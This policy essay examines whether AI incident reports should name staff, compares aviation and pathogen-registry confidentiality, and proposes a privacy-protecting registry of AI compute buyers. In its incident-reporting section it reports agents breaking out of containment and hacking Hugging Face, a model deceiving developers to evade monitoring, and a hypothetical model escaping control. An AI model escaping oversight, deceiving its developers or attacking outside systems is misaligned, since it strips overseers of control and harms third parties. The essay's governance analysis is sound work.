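Neighbours and others have practical reasons to want to know who owns large computing sites and where they are. Residents of Hood County, Texas, blame a bitcoin mine's cooling fans for hearing loss and other health problems, and they can hardly complain to an owner they can't identify. Regional water planners need to know where large users are, but only 90 of the 377 sites in a Texas survey had replied by August 2026. Four journalists and a resident of McLennan County requested the survey responses. A contractor with an unpaid bill, or a worker injured on the site, may also need to know which company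 owns a local subsidiary.

Secrecy can also provoke the hostility it is meant to prevent. Officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, refused at a public meeting to say whether they had signed confidentiality agreements with a data-centre developer. A video of the refusal spread online, and people from around the country sent violent messages. The township had no data centre planned and had suspended such projects. Its supervisor, Greg Carnes, told Scripps News that the officials could simply have answered no.

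Openness doesn't always prevent threats, though. The council in Marshall, Michigan, banned new data centres for one year, as opponents wanted, and received a death threat ten days later. Police have not said whether the sender supported or opposed data centres.

Officials and companies may exaggerate threats, or treat protest as a sign of violence to come. In a Straight Arrow News report on the first Texas lawsuit, republished by The Texas Tribune, Houston lawyer Joseph Larsen said that public bodies often cite terrorism to withhold records and that the burden of proof is low. In Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, similarly complained that leaked police reports on "anti-tech extremism" are of a kind that often concerns vague or innocent behaviour. After threats to its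 leaders, Emporia, Kansas, moved two meetings online and dropped public comment, so peaceful residents lost their chance to speak.

Counts of incidents need checking for the same reason. Two days after the firebomb, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot outside Altman's property. Hoodline (2026) counted it among three incidents at the address in one weekend, although OpenAI had told investigators that it seemed unrelated to Altman. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says prosecutors have inflated a "vandalism case" and exploited a client's mental illness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. A court has yet to decide what Moreno-Gama intended, but the fire at the gate and the list of addresses are enough reason to take the danger seriously.

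Most of this scrutiny requires facts about companies. The neighbours in Hood County need to know which company runs the fans and how much power it uses. They also need to know whom to call, but a staffed office number is enough for that. Sometimes scrutiny does require an individual's name. If a councillor who voted for a data centre secretly owned 10 percent of it, a reporter would need the councillor's name and the size of the stake, but not their home address.

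## Whether incident reports should name staff

New York, California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials, but none requires the report to name the staff involved. Names can still reach officials in other ways, and the reporting rules contain little about how officials may use those names.

### What the reports must contain

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a report of a critical safety incident gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer must file the report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident occurred.

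Few events will qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

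California's SB 53 requires the same four items, with a 15-day deadline. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention staff privacy. Officials can share the reports with the governor, legislators and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they may get redacted versions.

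The public will instead get summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report by 1 January 2027, and New York's office must produce annual reports from 2028. Both offices must anonymise and aggregate the information, which would be very hard in a year with only one incident to report. Readers could probably guess the company, and people in the industry might guess the team.

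The first of the EU's two sets of rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, whose providers report incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has fields for the name, email address, phone number and postal address of both the provider's contact person and the "initial reporter" of the incident. It has no field for the people who built the system, and its only question about the operator at the time is whether they were a professional user.

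The second set covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires nine kinds of information, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These include the chain of events, the available evidence and a root cause analysis that covers any failed safeguards. The list also includes the "victim or affected group" but not any member of staff.

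| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Names required | Public access to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Exempt from the records law |
| California | 15 days | None | Exempt from the records law |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Contact person and initial reporter, in the draft form | No blanket exemption |
| EU, models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No staff names among the nine items | No blanket exemption |

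The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The EU's law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse to release a document if doing so would harm someone's privacy. But national authorities apply their own countries' access laws, so a name in a report on a high-risk system may be better protected in one member state than in another.

### Where names enter anyway

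Suppose an engineer at a large developer turns off a monitoring system for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. A model then escapes the company's control, and someone is injured. The company could truthfully tell New York that "monitoring was inactive for six hours" without mentioning the engineer.

The EU's root cause analysis would be harder to write without naming staff, because it has to explain why the safeguard failed. The company might write "an engineer", but the logs attached as evidence would probably show a username beside the command that turned off the monitoring. Chat messages from that night could name the engineer's manager and everyone else on shift. Companies that follow the code must keep their documentation for at least five years, so the names would remain in the company's files even if it removed them from the report.

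Investigators will also ask for witnesses. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate each incident and cooperate with the authorities. New York's office can issue regulations requiring more information after an incident, so it could ask for names without a new law.

Some of the people named will never have worked for the developer. The code requires companies to let users, outside developers and others report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Members of the public can report incidents directly to officials in both states, and neither law stops them from naming an employee they blame.

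The company might name the engineer too. Under New York's law, a large developer may still argue that another "person", a term that includes individuals, was responsible for the harm. A developer facing a lawsuit could therefore blame the engineer in open court, even though the incident report was confidential.

### What a name can add

The engineer can explain things that the logs don't record. Perhaps a manager ordered the shutdown, or the system had raised so many false alarms that week that everyone was ignoring it. An investigator who can't find the engineer may conclude that one person was careless and miss the reason the mistake was easy to make.

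Names also make it possible to notice when the same person keeps failing. In 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had failed three test flights for pilot's certificates before joining the airline but had told it about only one. Congress responded by ordering a national database of pilots' records, which airlines must check before hiring a pilot but the public can't search.

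AI has no equivalent, partly because AI engineers don't need a licence. An engineer who caused an incident at one company could join another without the new employer knowing. But nobody has shown that repeated failures by individuals cause many AI incidents, and a record that future employers could see might end engineers' careers over mistakes that better software would have prevented.

The third argument is that an executive who cut the monitoring budget may never have to answer for it if the report blames only "the company". British bank regulation deals with this by assigning responsibility in advance. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine them personally if they fail to take reasonable steps.

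Regulators used this system after the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018 and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 they fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly supervised a key supplier. They did not need a list of the technicians who worked on the move, because the bank had already told them who was in charge.

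### Liability for designated staff

The same approach can put the wrong person at risk. Critics objected that the 2024 Commerce draft for cloud providers exposed designated employees to personal liability. Someone at each provider would have had to run the identity checks and prepare the yearly certification, and the penalties, including prison, could fall on individuals as well as companies.

An honest mistake would not have been a crime, because prosecutors would have had to prove that the violation was wilful. But civil fines under the same emergency-powers law do not depend on intent, so an employee could in principle have been fined for an error. Companies would probably have paid the fines for most employees, though a small web host might not have been able to afford it.

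Abarca ran the bank's technology and could have delayed the move. A compliance officer at a cloud provider may have no power to turn away an $11 million customer whom the sales team wants to keep. Making that officer liable gives the company someone to blame, but it doesn't give anyone a better reason to refuse the customer. If lawmakers want personal liability, they should apply it to an executive who can stop the sale or the training run. New York's law imposes no special penalty on a developer's three named contacts for holding that role.

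### How NASA handles a named report

The main argument against naming staff is that people stop reporting mistakes when the reports can be used against them. Aviation regulators ran into this problem in the 1970s.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their approach instructions and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

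The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect incident reports. Many pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and started the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker who makes or sees a mistake fills in a form. One part, called the identification strip, asks for the person's name and contact details. NASA then handles the report in several steps:

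1. Staff check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, they send it on with the name attached. Accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice. The FAA receives both kinds.
2. Experienced analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, read the remaining reports and look for urgent hazards. They can warn the FAA or an airport about a hazard without revealing who reported it.
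3. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. This is the main reason for asking for a name in the first place.
4. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes names and other identifying details from the text.
5. Analysts add selected reports to a database that anyone can search.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules bar the agency from using the report as evidence when it seeks a penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar data, it can record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This second protection applies only if the pilot filed a report within ten days, with the stamped strip as proof, and had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The mistake must also have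 been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Some pilots probably file mainly for the protection, but they may still describe hazards that nobody else has reported.

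Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made reports from air traffic controllers confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment in most cases. The country's air traffic control company received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in the first year after. The law also made reporting compulsory, and some of the extra reports must have been about trivial matters, so protection from punishment can't account for the whole increase. But controllers had evidently known about hundreds of incidents they had not reported.

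Developers can't copy NASA's system unchanged for the incidents that New York and California require them to report. Most of those incidents involve death or injury, so in aviation they would count as accidents, and NASA would pass on the reporter's name. The system is better suited to near misses, such as when an engineer finds that monitoring was off for six hours but no harm resulted. New York and California generally don't require reports of near misses. The EU's code does ask for information on patterns connected to a serious incident, including data on near misses.

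Removing names may also protect staff less in an industry with few companies. A pilot's report is hard to trace among 100,000 others from hundreds of airlines and airports, but a report about a monitoring failure at one of a handful of large AI developers could point to a team of ten people even with every name removed.

AI incident reports also come from companies, which can be fined up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, if they fail to report. The fines give a company a reason to file that a frightened pilot doesn't have. But the company must first learn about the incident, and it often depends on the engineer to admit the mistake. If it fires the first engineer who admits one, the next may turn the monitoring back on and say nothing.

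### The controller killed after Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people on board died, many of them children on a school trip. Skyguide, a Swiss company, was responsible for air traffic control in the area. Its controller, Peter Nielsen, was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off part of the collision-warning system and the main telephone lines for maintenance.

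Nielsen noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard warning system signalled them to climb, but they followed Nielsen's instruction. The cargo plane's crew were also descending, as their own warning system had signalled.

Vitaly Kaloyev lost his wife and two children on the Russian jet. In February 2004 he went to Nielsen's home in Kloten, near Zurich, and stabbed him to death.

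It isn't clear where Kaloyev first learned the controller's name. He questioned Skyguide's managers about the controller at a memorial event in 2003. According to press accounts, a private detective in Moscow found Nielsen's address, and a neighbour pointed out the house when Kaloyev arrived with the name on a piece of paper. The published accident report was not the source, because German investigators released it in May 2004, three months after the killing, and it refers to the controllers by their roles.

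Leaving Nielsen's name out of the official report did not protect him, because Kaloyev had the determination and money to find him anyway. The case is weak evidence that confidential reports keep staff safe, though publishing the name would have made Kaloyev's search easier and might have helped other angry relatives find Nielsen too.

The case also shows that naming one person can badly misplace the blame. Kaloyev attacked the controller who had spoken to the pilots, but that controller had not chosen the staffing rules. The investigators found that Skyguide's management had tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers of negligent homicide.

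### Investigators, regulators and the public

An investigator trying to find out why monitoring failed needs to talk to the engineer, and usually to the engineer's manager and colleagues. But the investigator does not need their names in the first report, which may go to dozens of officials. The company could write "Engineer A" and "Manager B" in that report and give the investigator the names separately.

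A regulator deciding whether the company broke the law needs names less, because it can usually work from the sequence of events and the roles of the people involved. It needs an individual's name if it suspects that person of lying, destroying evidence or committing a crime, or if the law makes a particular executive responsible.

In American aviation, the FAA enforces the rules, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and NASA collects confidential reports. AI has no such separation. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. An engineer who speaks freely to help that office find the cause of an accident may also be helping to build a case against their employer or themselves. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that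 assurance is for the company and doesn't stop it from punishing the engineer.

The public has the weakest claim to names. Under international standards for accident investigation, investigators should not publish the names of the people involved. Readers of an AI incident report mostly need to know which company and model were involved, what went wrong and what the company has changed. A description such as "the on-call engineer, working alone after a 14-hour shift" is more useful to them than a name, because it shows working conditions that other companies could also fix.

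Senior executives are an exception. If a chief executive overruled the safety team to release a model, the public has a good reason to know, and readers can usually work out the name from the title anyway. A criminal trial would also normally make a defendant's name public, but only after prosecutors had shown enough evidence to bring charges.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers report on other people, often their own managers, and may need protection from the company that files the official incident report. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

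Large developers must also give these employees a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. To do both, a company needs something like a numbered mailbox that the employee can check without giving a name. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any whom the report accuses.

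Whistleblower reports to the state are exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on them each year from 2027, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

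SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed this group. Lawmakers removed contractors, according to a bill analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). An engineer outside this group must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

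The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. However, New York's general labour law protects workers who report serious dangers to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It generally bars people who handle a report from revealing the whistleblower's identity to anyone else without consent, though a court case or official investigation can override this.

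None of these rules can conceal the identity of a whistleblower whose report contains facts that only three people knew. Suppose our engineer left the monitoring off because a manager told them to in a meeting with only one other colleague present. If that colleague reports the order anonymously, the manager will have two suspects. Investigators can protect the colleague better by getting the same facts from another source, such as the meeting invitation or the maintenance log, before they question the manager.

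## Safeguards for registered identities

Since 2003 the US government has run a confidential registry of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, and of the people who work with them. It is probably the closest existing model for a compute registry. It covers a few hundred organisations, and Congress wrote its confidentiality rules into law.

### What the pathogen registry collects

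Congress ordered the registry in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to media companies and congressional offices, killing five people. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin to register and have a lawful purpose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the registry with the Department of Agriculture.

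A laboratory must list the pathogens it holds and the building and room where it keeps them. It also gives the name, date of birth and job title of everyone who needs access, according to CDC's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020). CDC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2023) adds email addresses and phone numbers. Neither document lists staff members' home addresses or Social Security numbers.

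CDC gives each person an identification number to use when sending further details to the FBI for a background check. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and security databases and gives CDC its assessment. Anyone refused access must be told and can ask for a review.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 its registry covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people with active assessments, or about 39 people per organisation. Officials refused access to 18 people. A compute registry could grow in the same way if it listed everyone able to log in to a large cluster, but it would stay much smaller if it listed only companies and their main owners.

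### How well the secrecy has held

The statute bars the main federal agencies involved from releasing the database under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. They must also withhold registration papers that identify a laboratory, details of its security, and its reports of thefts, losses and releases. In an inspection report, however, an agency may withhold the laboratory's identity only if it determines that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. None of these restrictions limits what Congress can see.

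This exemption makes it harder for a thief to find out who holds which pathogen and keeps staff names from strangers. There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing the whole database. But the exemption binds only federal agencies, and some of the information has become public in other ways.

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella*, a listed bacterium, and fell ill. A watchdog group called the Sunshine Project learned of the case through a request under Texas's public-records law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The university reported the case to CDC only in April 2007, after the group's inquiry, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). CDC then ordered the laboratory to stop all its work on listed pathogens. The Sunshine Project published that order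 while CDC was still refusing to name the pathogens affected, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

CDC has also mistakenly released information it was trying to withhold. In a dispute over a University of Hawaii laboratory, it blacked out the university's name and the safety violations its inspectors had found. But the university advertised the laboratory on its website, and CDC later discovered that it had already given another requester a letter listing the violations in full. Berzon (2019), in *Civil Beat Law Ctr. v. CDC*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that CDC could not hide a laboratory's identity in every inspection report without giving specific reasons each time. The court let CDC withhold the inspectors' names, because someone might target them for what they knew about the laboratory's weak points.

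Secrecy has seriously weakened oversight. The regulators' first public report, issued in 2016, did not name the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, although the press had widely identified it as the source of live anthrax shipped by mistake. Beth Willis, a laboratory safety advocate in Maryland, called such aggregate information "useless to communities", according to the South China Morning Post's *Hundreds of safety incidents with bioterror germs reported by secretive US labs*. The regulators replied that naming laboratories could make them reluctant to disclose incidents, WKYC reported. This is a serious argument, and NASA removed names from pilots' reports for much the same reason.

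The case for withholding information is less convincing when the regulator is protecting itself. CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016) reports that CDC's laboratories had been cited for serious violations six times since 2003, which CDC admitted only after a newspaper's records request. A compute registry's exemption from disclosure should therefore cover owners' details, contact people and the security of buildings, but not the names of companies that break the rules. The exemption should also apply to state agencies that receive copies.

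### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Collecting fewer personal details is the most dependable safeguard against theft and harassment, because nobody can steal a home address from a provider that never asked for it. But it also makes people harder to tell apart. Suppose 1,000 people share a name with someone on a sanctions list, and their births are spread evenly over 50 years. About two of them would also share the listed person's month and year of birth (1,000 ÷ 600), but usually none would share the full birth date (1,000 ÷ 18,250 ≈ 0.05). A checker could use the full date for the sanctions search and then store only the month and year.

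An office that designs its own form, as New York's will, can keep adding questions, so the statute should specify which fields the form may include as well as which it must.

The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that providers promptly destroy their copies of identity documents. A provider that did so could still keep a note of the type of document, the date, the result and the employee responsible. US banks may already keep a description of a customer's document instead of a copy.

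After a company deletes its copy of a passport, investigators can't re-examine it if someone later suspects a forgery. Keeping the copy for 30 days would leave time for a second check. Deletion also fails if a contractor's system saves everything by default or if old backups survive, so an auditor has to search for leftover files rather than accept the company's policy as proof. CDC relies less on deletion for the pathogen registry, where it keeps personal records for ten years.

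### Role accounts and separate files

Tarn Biologics could give a regulator the email address "compute-duty@" and a phone number that someone always answers, instead of the engineer's name. The address would still work if the engineer left, and a stranger who obtained the file would not have a specific person to harass.

A role account would make it harder for regulators to establish who had received a warning or ordered a training run, so Tarn should keep an internal list of who was on duty, which investigators could demand after an incident. Role accounts usually fail because nobody reads them. A regulator could send a test message twice a year and require a named contact from any company that didn't reply.

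Providers can also store names separately from compute records. The provider's technical staff would see that customer 48213 was using 5,000 chips, while a small compliance team held the file linking that customer number to Tarn. A bribed support worker could then copy usage data or names, but not both. Investigators would need a little more time to join the files, and auditors would have to check that the files still matched.

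Replacing names with numbers works badly for famous customers. If only one company in the country rents 100,000 chips, people can identify it from the size of its rental. Invoices also list names alongside amounts, so the accounts department needs the same protection as the identity file.

### Controlling who looks

Access logs are meant to deter officials from looking people up out of curiosity or malice. CDC limits routine access to staff with security clearances, automatically records attempts by unauthorised people, and compares its lists of users every quarter. These measures do less to stop an official with a valid account from opening a file without good reason.

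In 2015, US Secret Service employees looked up an old job application from Jason Chaffetz, a congressman who was investigating the agency, and someone leaked it. The logs helped investigators identify 45 employees who had opened the record, but only after the leak. *Secret Service database still vulnerable to improper access* (Dissent, 2016), a post on a site that tracks data breaches, relays an inspector general's finding that the controls were still inadequate a year later.

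A well-designed registry would require officials to enter a case number before opening a buyer's record, and an independent reviewer would check a random sample of these searches each week. Opening a record could also require a second official's approval, although a supervisor who wanted the information for an improper purpose could still approve the request. Waiting for approval would slow urgent cases, so officials would need an emergency override that triggered a review the next day.

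Requiring legal process for the release of records protects people from other agencies. An immigration officer who wanted the login records of Tarn's engineer would have to justify the request to someone outside the immigration service. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that under the Stored Communications Act, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's name, but records of the internet addresses used to log in may need a court order. These requirements slow investigations, and investigators with only a vague suspicion may get nothing. Some agencies can also issue subpoenas without asking a judge, so a statute that required only "legal process" might change little.

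The pathogen registry shows how a limit on use can weaken. The statute allows the Attorney General to check the submitted names against databases for the "sole purpose" of finding barred or suspected people, but CDC may share its copy for other purposes. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a person's written consent before a federal agency discloses their record, with 12 exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. One exception covers "routine uses", which an agency announces in a public notice. CDC has announced 12 routine uses, including one that lets it send a record indicating a possible violation of any law to the agency that enforces that law, even a foreign agency.

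A compute statute could list the permitted uses itself and forbid the agency to add more. A later Congress could still change the list, but only by a public vote.

The pathogen statute's penalties for leaks are weaker than its large fines make them appear. Those fines, up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, are for breaking the registry's rules, which mostly bind laboratories. An official who wilfully leaks a personal record commits a misdemeanour under the Privacy Act, with a maximum fine of $5,000. That Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it would not protect a Canadian who owned a third of a company on a compute register.

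Tax law is much harsher. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who had leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, to five years in prison. The threat of prison did not stop him, though it may deter officials with weaker motives, and nobody could make the records secret again. A compute law with similar penalties should exempt disclosures to Congress and inspectors general, or officials could use it to silence a colleague who reported misuse of the register.

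People whose details have leaked need to know quickly, so they can watch for fraud, warn their families or change a phone number. The risk of tipping off a suspect may justify a short delay if a judge agrees, but delays more often have no such justification. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, took more than 800 days to tell a handful of people that it had exposed their data, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* found that Environmental Protection Agency staff failed to follow the reporting procedure after learning of a possible breach connected with the agency's register of facilities. A fixed deadline would help only if someone outside the agency also learned of the breach and could enforce the deadline.

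### Proving a fact without showing the papers

A cloud provider may need to know only that none of Tarn's main owners lives in a restricted country. A passport scan answers that question and also reveals a birth date, a photograph and a document number. Cryptographic credentials can answer the question alone:

1. Tarn shows its papers to a trusted body, such as a bank that already has to check its owners.
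2. The bank records the relevant facts in a digital file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the bank's public key, but only the bank can produce it.
3. When Tarn orders chips, the provider asks whether an owner with 25 percent or more lives in a restricted country.
4. Tarn's software sends back a proof that it holds a validly signed file and that, according to the file, the answer is no. The provider never sees the owners' names.

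The simplest version is selective disclosure, in which Tarn reveals some signed fields and hides the rest. With a zero-knowledge proof, Tarn can also prove a statement about the hidden data, such as that a stake is below 25 percent, without revealing the number.

A small example shows how someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose Tarn's secret is the number 7. Everyone can see the number 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23.

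- Tarn picks a random number, 4, keeps it to itself and sends the provider 2^4 = 16.
- The provider replies with a random challenge, 3.
- Tarn calculates 4 + (3 × 7) = 25 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (Dividing by 11 is safe because, in this arithmetic, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
- The provider checks that 2^3 and 16 × 13^3 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

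Someone who didn't know the 7 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, a chance of 1 in 11. The provider can't work out the 7 from the answer because it doesn't know the random 4. With numbers this small it could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. Proofs about signed files and hidden ownership stakes are more complicated, but they build on the same idea.

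Parts of this technology are in use. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its phone wallet and published the code. EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer residents a digital identity wallet that lets them share only selected details. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company ID numbers, supports a credential showing that a person acts for a company in a particular role. This would suit a role account, though it reveals the company's identity. No large cloud provider appears to accept a zero-knowledge credential in place of a customer check for access to AI chips.

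For a large order, the credential could hide Tarn's owners from the provider, but it could hardly hide Tarn itself, because the company would have to negotiate a contract and pay by bank transfer. A student renting one chip with a prepaid balance could stay anonymous more easily and would benefit more from the credential.

Anonymity also makes it easier to split an order. If Tarn used unlinkable credentials with three providers, nobody could add up its chips. To address this, Tarn could encrypt its registration number so that only the regulator can read it, and prove to the provider that the encrypted number matches the one in its credential. The decryption key could be divided between the regulator and a court, so that neither could read the number alone. But dividing the key would stop the regulator from routinely totalling orders, so lawmakers would have to choose between that protection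 and a running count.

The arrangement also depends on whoever checks the identity documents. A careless or corrupt bank could vouch for hundreds of front companies, and every provider would accept its signature.

Even a perfect credential proves only that someone controls a key issued to a registered buyer, and can't show who benefits from the computing. The buyer could pass its login to a barred company, resell some of the chips, or train a model for someone else and send them the finished file. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant device makes it harder to copy, but doesn't stop the buyer's staff from using it on another company's behalf.

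### A design for 5,000 chips

Suppose Tarn grows and rents 5,000 H100s for six months, at a cost of about $55 million. Those chips total 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law requiring customers above that threshold to register.

Tarn files its owners' details directly with the regulator, which avoids the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The regulator checks the details, destroys the passport copies after 30 days and gives Tarn a credential to show its provider. It stores the owners' file separately from the compute records.

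| Field | Provider | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, because it needs someone to bill and sue | Legal name and company number, to add up orders from several providers | Legal name, so that outsiders can notice a company that is missing |
| Owners | Proof that they passed the check, so that support staff have no names to sell | Name, country, stake, and month and year of birth, to find barred owners and people behind several buyers | Nothing, because their names would add risk and say little about safety |
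| Contact | The engineer's name and a role account, to know who may give instructions | Role account and a staffed phone line, because officials need an answer from the company | A general company mailbox, so that people can complain without finding an employee |
| Address | Registered office, for contracts and legal papers | Registered office and main workplace, so that an inspector can visit | Country of headquarters, which shows whose laws apply without directing anyone to a door |
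| Amount of compute | Exact chip-hours, because it bills for them | Peak number of chips and quarterly total, to compare with legal thresholds | A broad band, six months late, to show the scale without exposing current plans |
| Purpose | "Training" or "running a model", to notice a change in use | The same, plus a short description of large training runs, to decide which safety rules apply | National totals for each category, because one company's purpose could be a trade secret |

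Providers would probably resist the arrangement in the second row, because they could still be penalised if an owner whose name they had never seen turned out to be under sanctions. The law would have to protect providers that relied on a valid credential in good faith. The arrangement would also remove a check, since a provider's compliance team sometimes recognises a name that an official has missed.

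The last column is the easiest to dispute. Someone who thought that publishing even a company's name would attract violence could remove the column and keep the whole register confidential. Judging by the pathogen registry, the public would then learn about failures mainly from leaks, lawsuits and records requests.

### Testing the design

A hacker who broke into the provider's systems would get Tarn's name, its usage and the engineer's contact details. The hacker could use these to commit a convincing fraud, such as sending a fake invoice, but would find no records of passports or owners. The regulator's files are a more valuable target. At most four people can each own 25 percent of a company, so a register of 100 companies would list at most 400 owners at that level. Their names and birth months would still help a criminal looking for rich targets, although the criminal would have to find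 their home addresses elsewhere.

An official at the regulator who was merely curious about what Tarn's investor owned would have to enter a case number and persuade a colleague to approve the search. If the official invented a case, the false record would be there for the reviewer to find. The design offers much less protection if the government decides to use the register for immigration or tax enforcement. Officials would then be following orders, and the only remaining safeguard would be the statute's list of permitted uses, if a court were willing to enforce it.

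A hostile activist would learn from the public list that Tarn is an American company that recently rented between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. The activist could find the founder on Tarn's website, and perhaps the engineer on a professional networking site. The investor would stay hidden unless another public record showed the connection. The list would still draw attention to a little-known company whose office anyone could look up. After a credible threat, Tarn should be able to ask for publication to be delayed until a set date.

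A front company with genuine papers would pass most easily, because the regulator would give it a credential that the provider would accept. The pathogen registry has the same weakness, since it lists only the laboratories that come forward. Officials have learned of at least 100 cases since 2003 in which unregistered facilities discovered that they held listed pathogens or toxins, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, though many may not have known they had them.

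A laboratory in Reedley, California, is closer to a deliberate front. The House Select Committee on the CCP alleges in *Select Committee in depth video outlining investigation into biolab in Reedley California* that the laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, used a false name and a new network of companies to acquire thousands of vials of biological material. The public findings don't establish that the laboratory held anything it had to register. A city code-enforcement officer found the laboratory in 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming through a wall.

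The best clues to Tarn's imitator would be the source of the $55 million, an office with no staff, or the same person appearing behind several buyers. The regulator could look for all of these, but the design makes it harder for anyone else to help. Reporters tested Megaspeed's story by comparing company filings and visiting addresses, but here they would have neither the owners' names nor the street address. Approved journalists and researchers could have access to the owners' file, as the EU now allows for its company ownership registers, with their searches logged in the same way as officials' searches.
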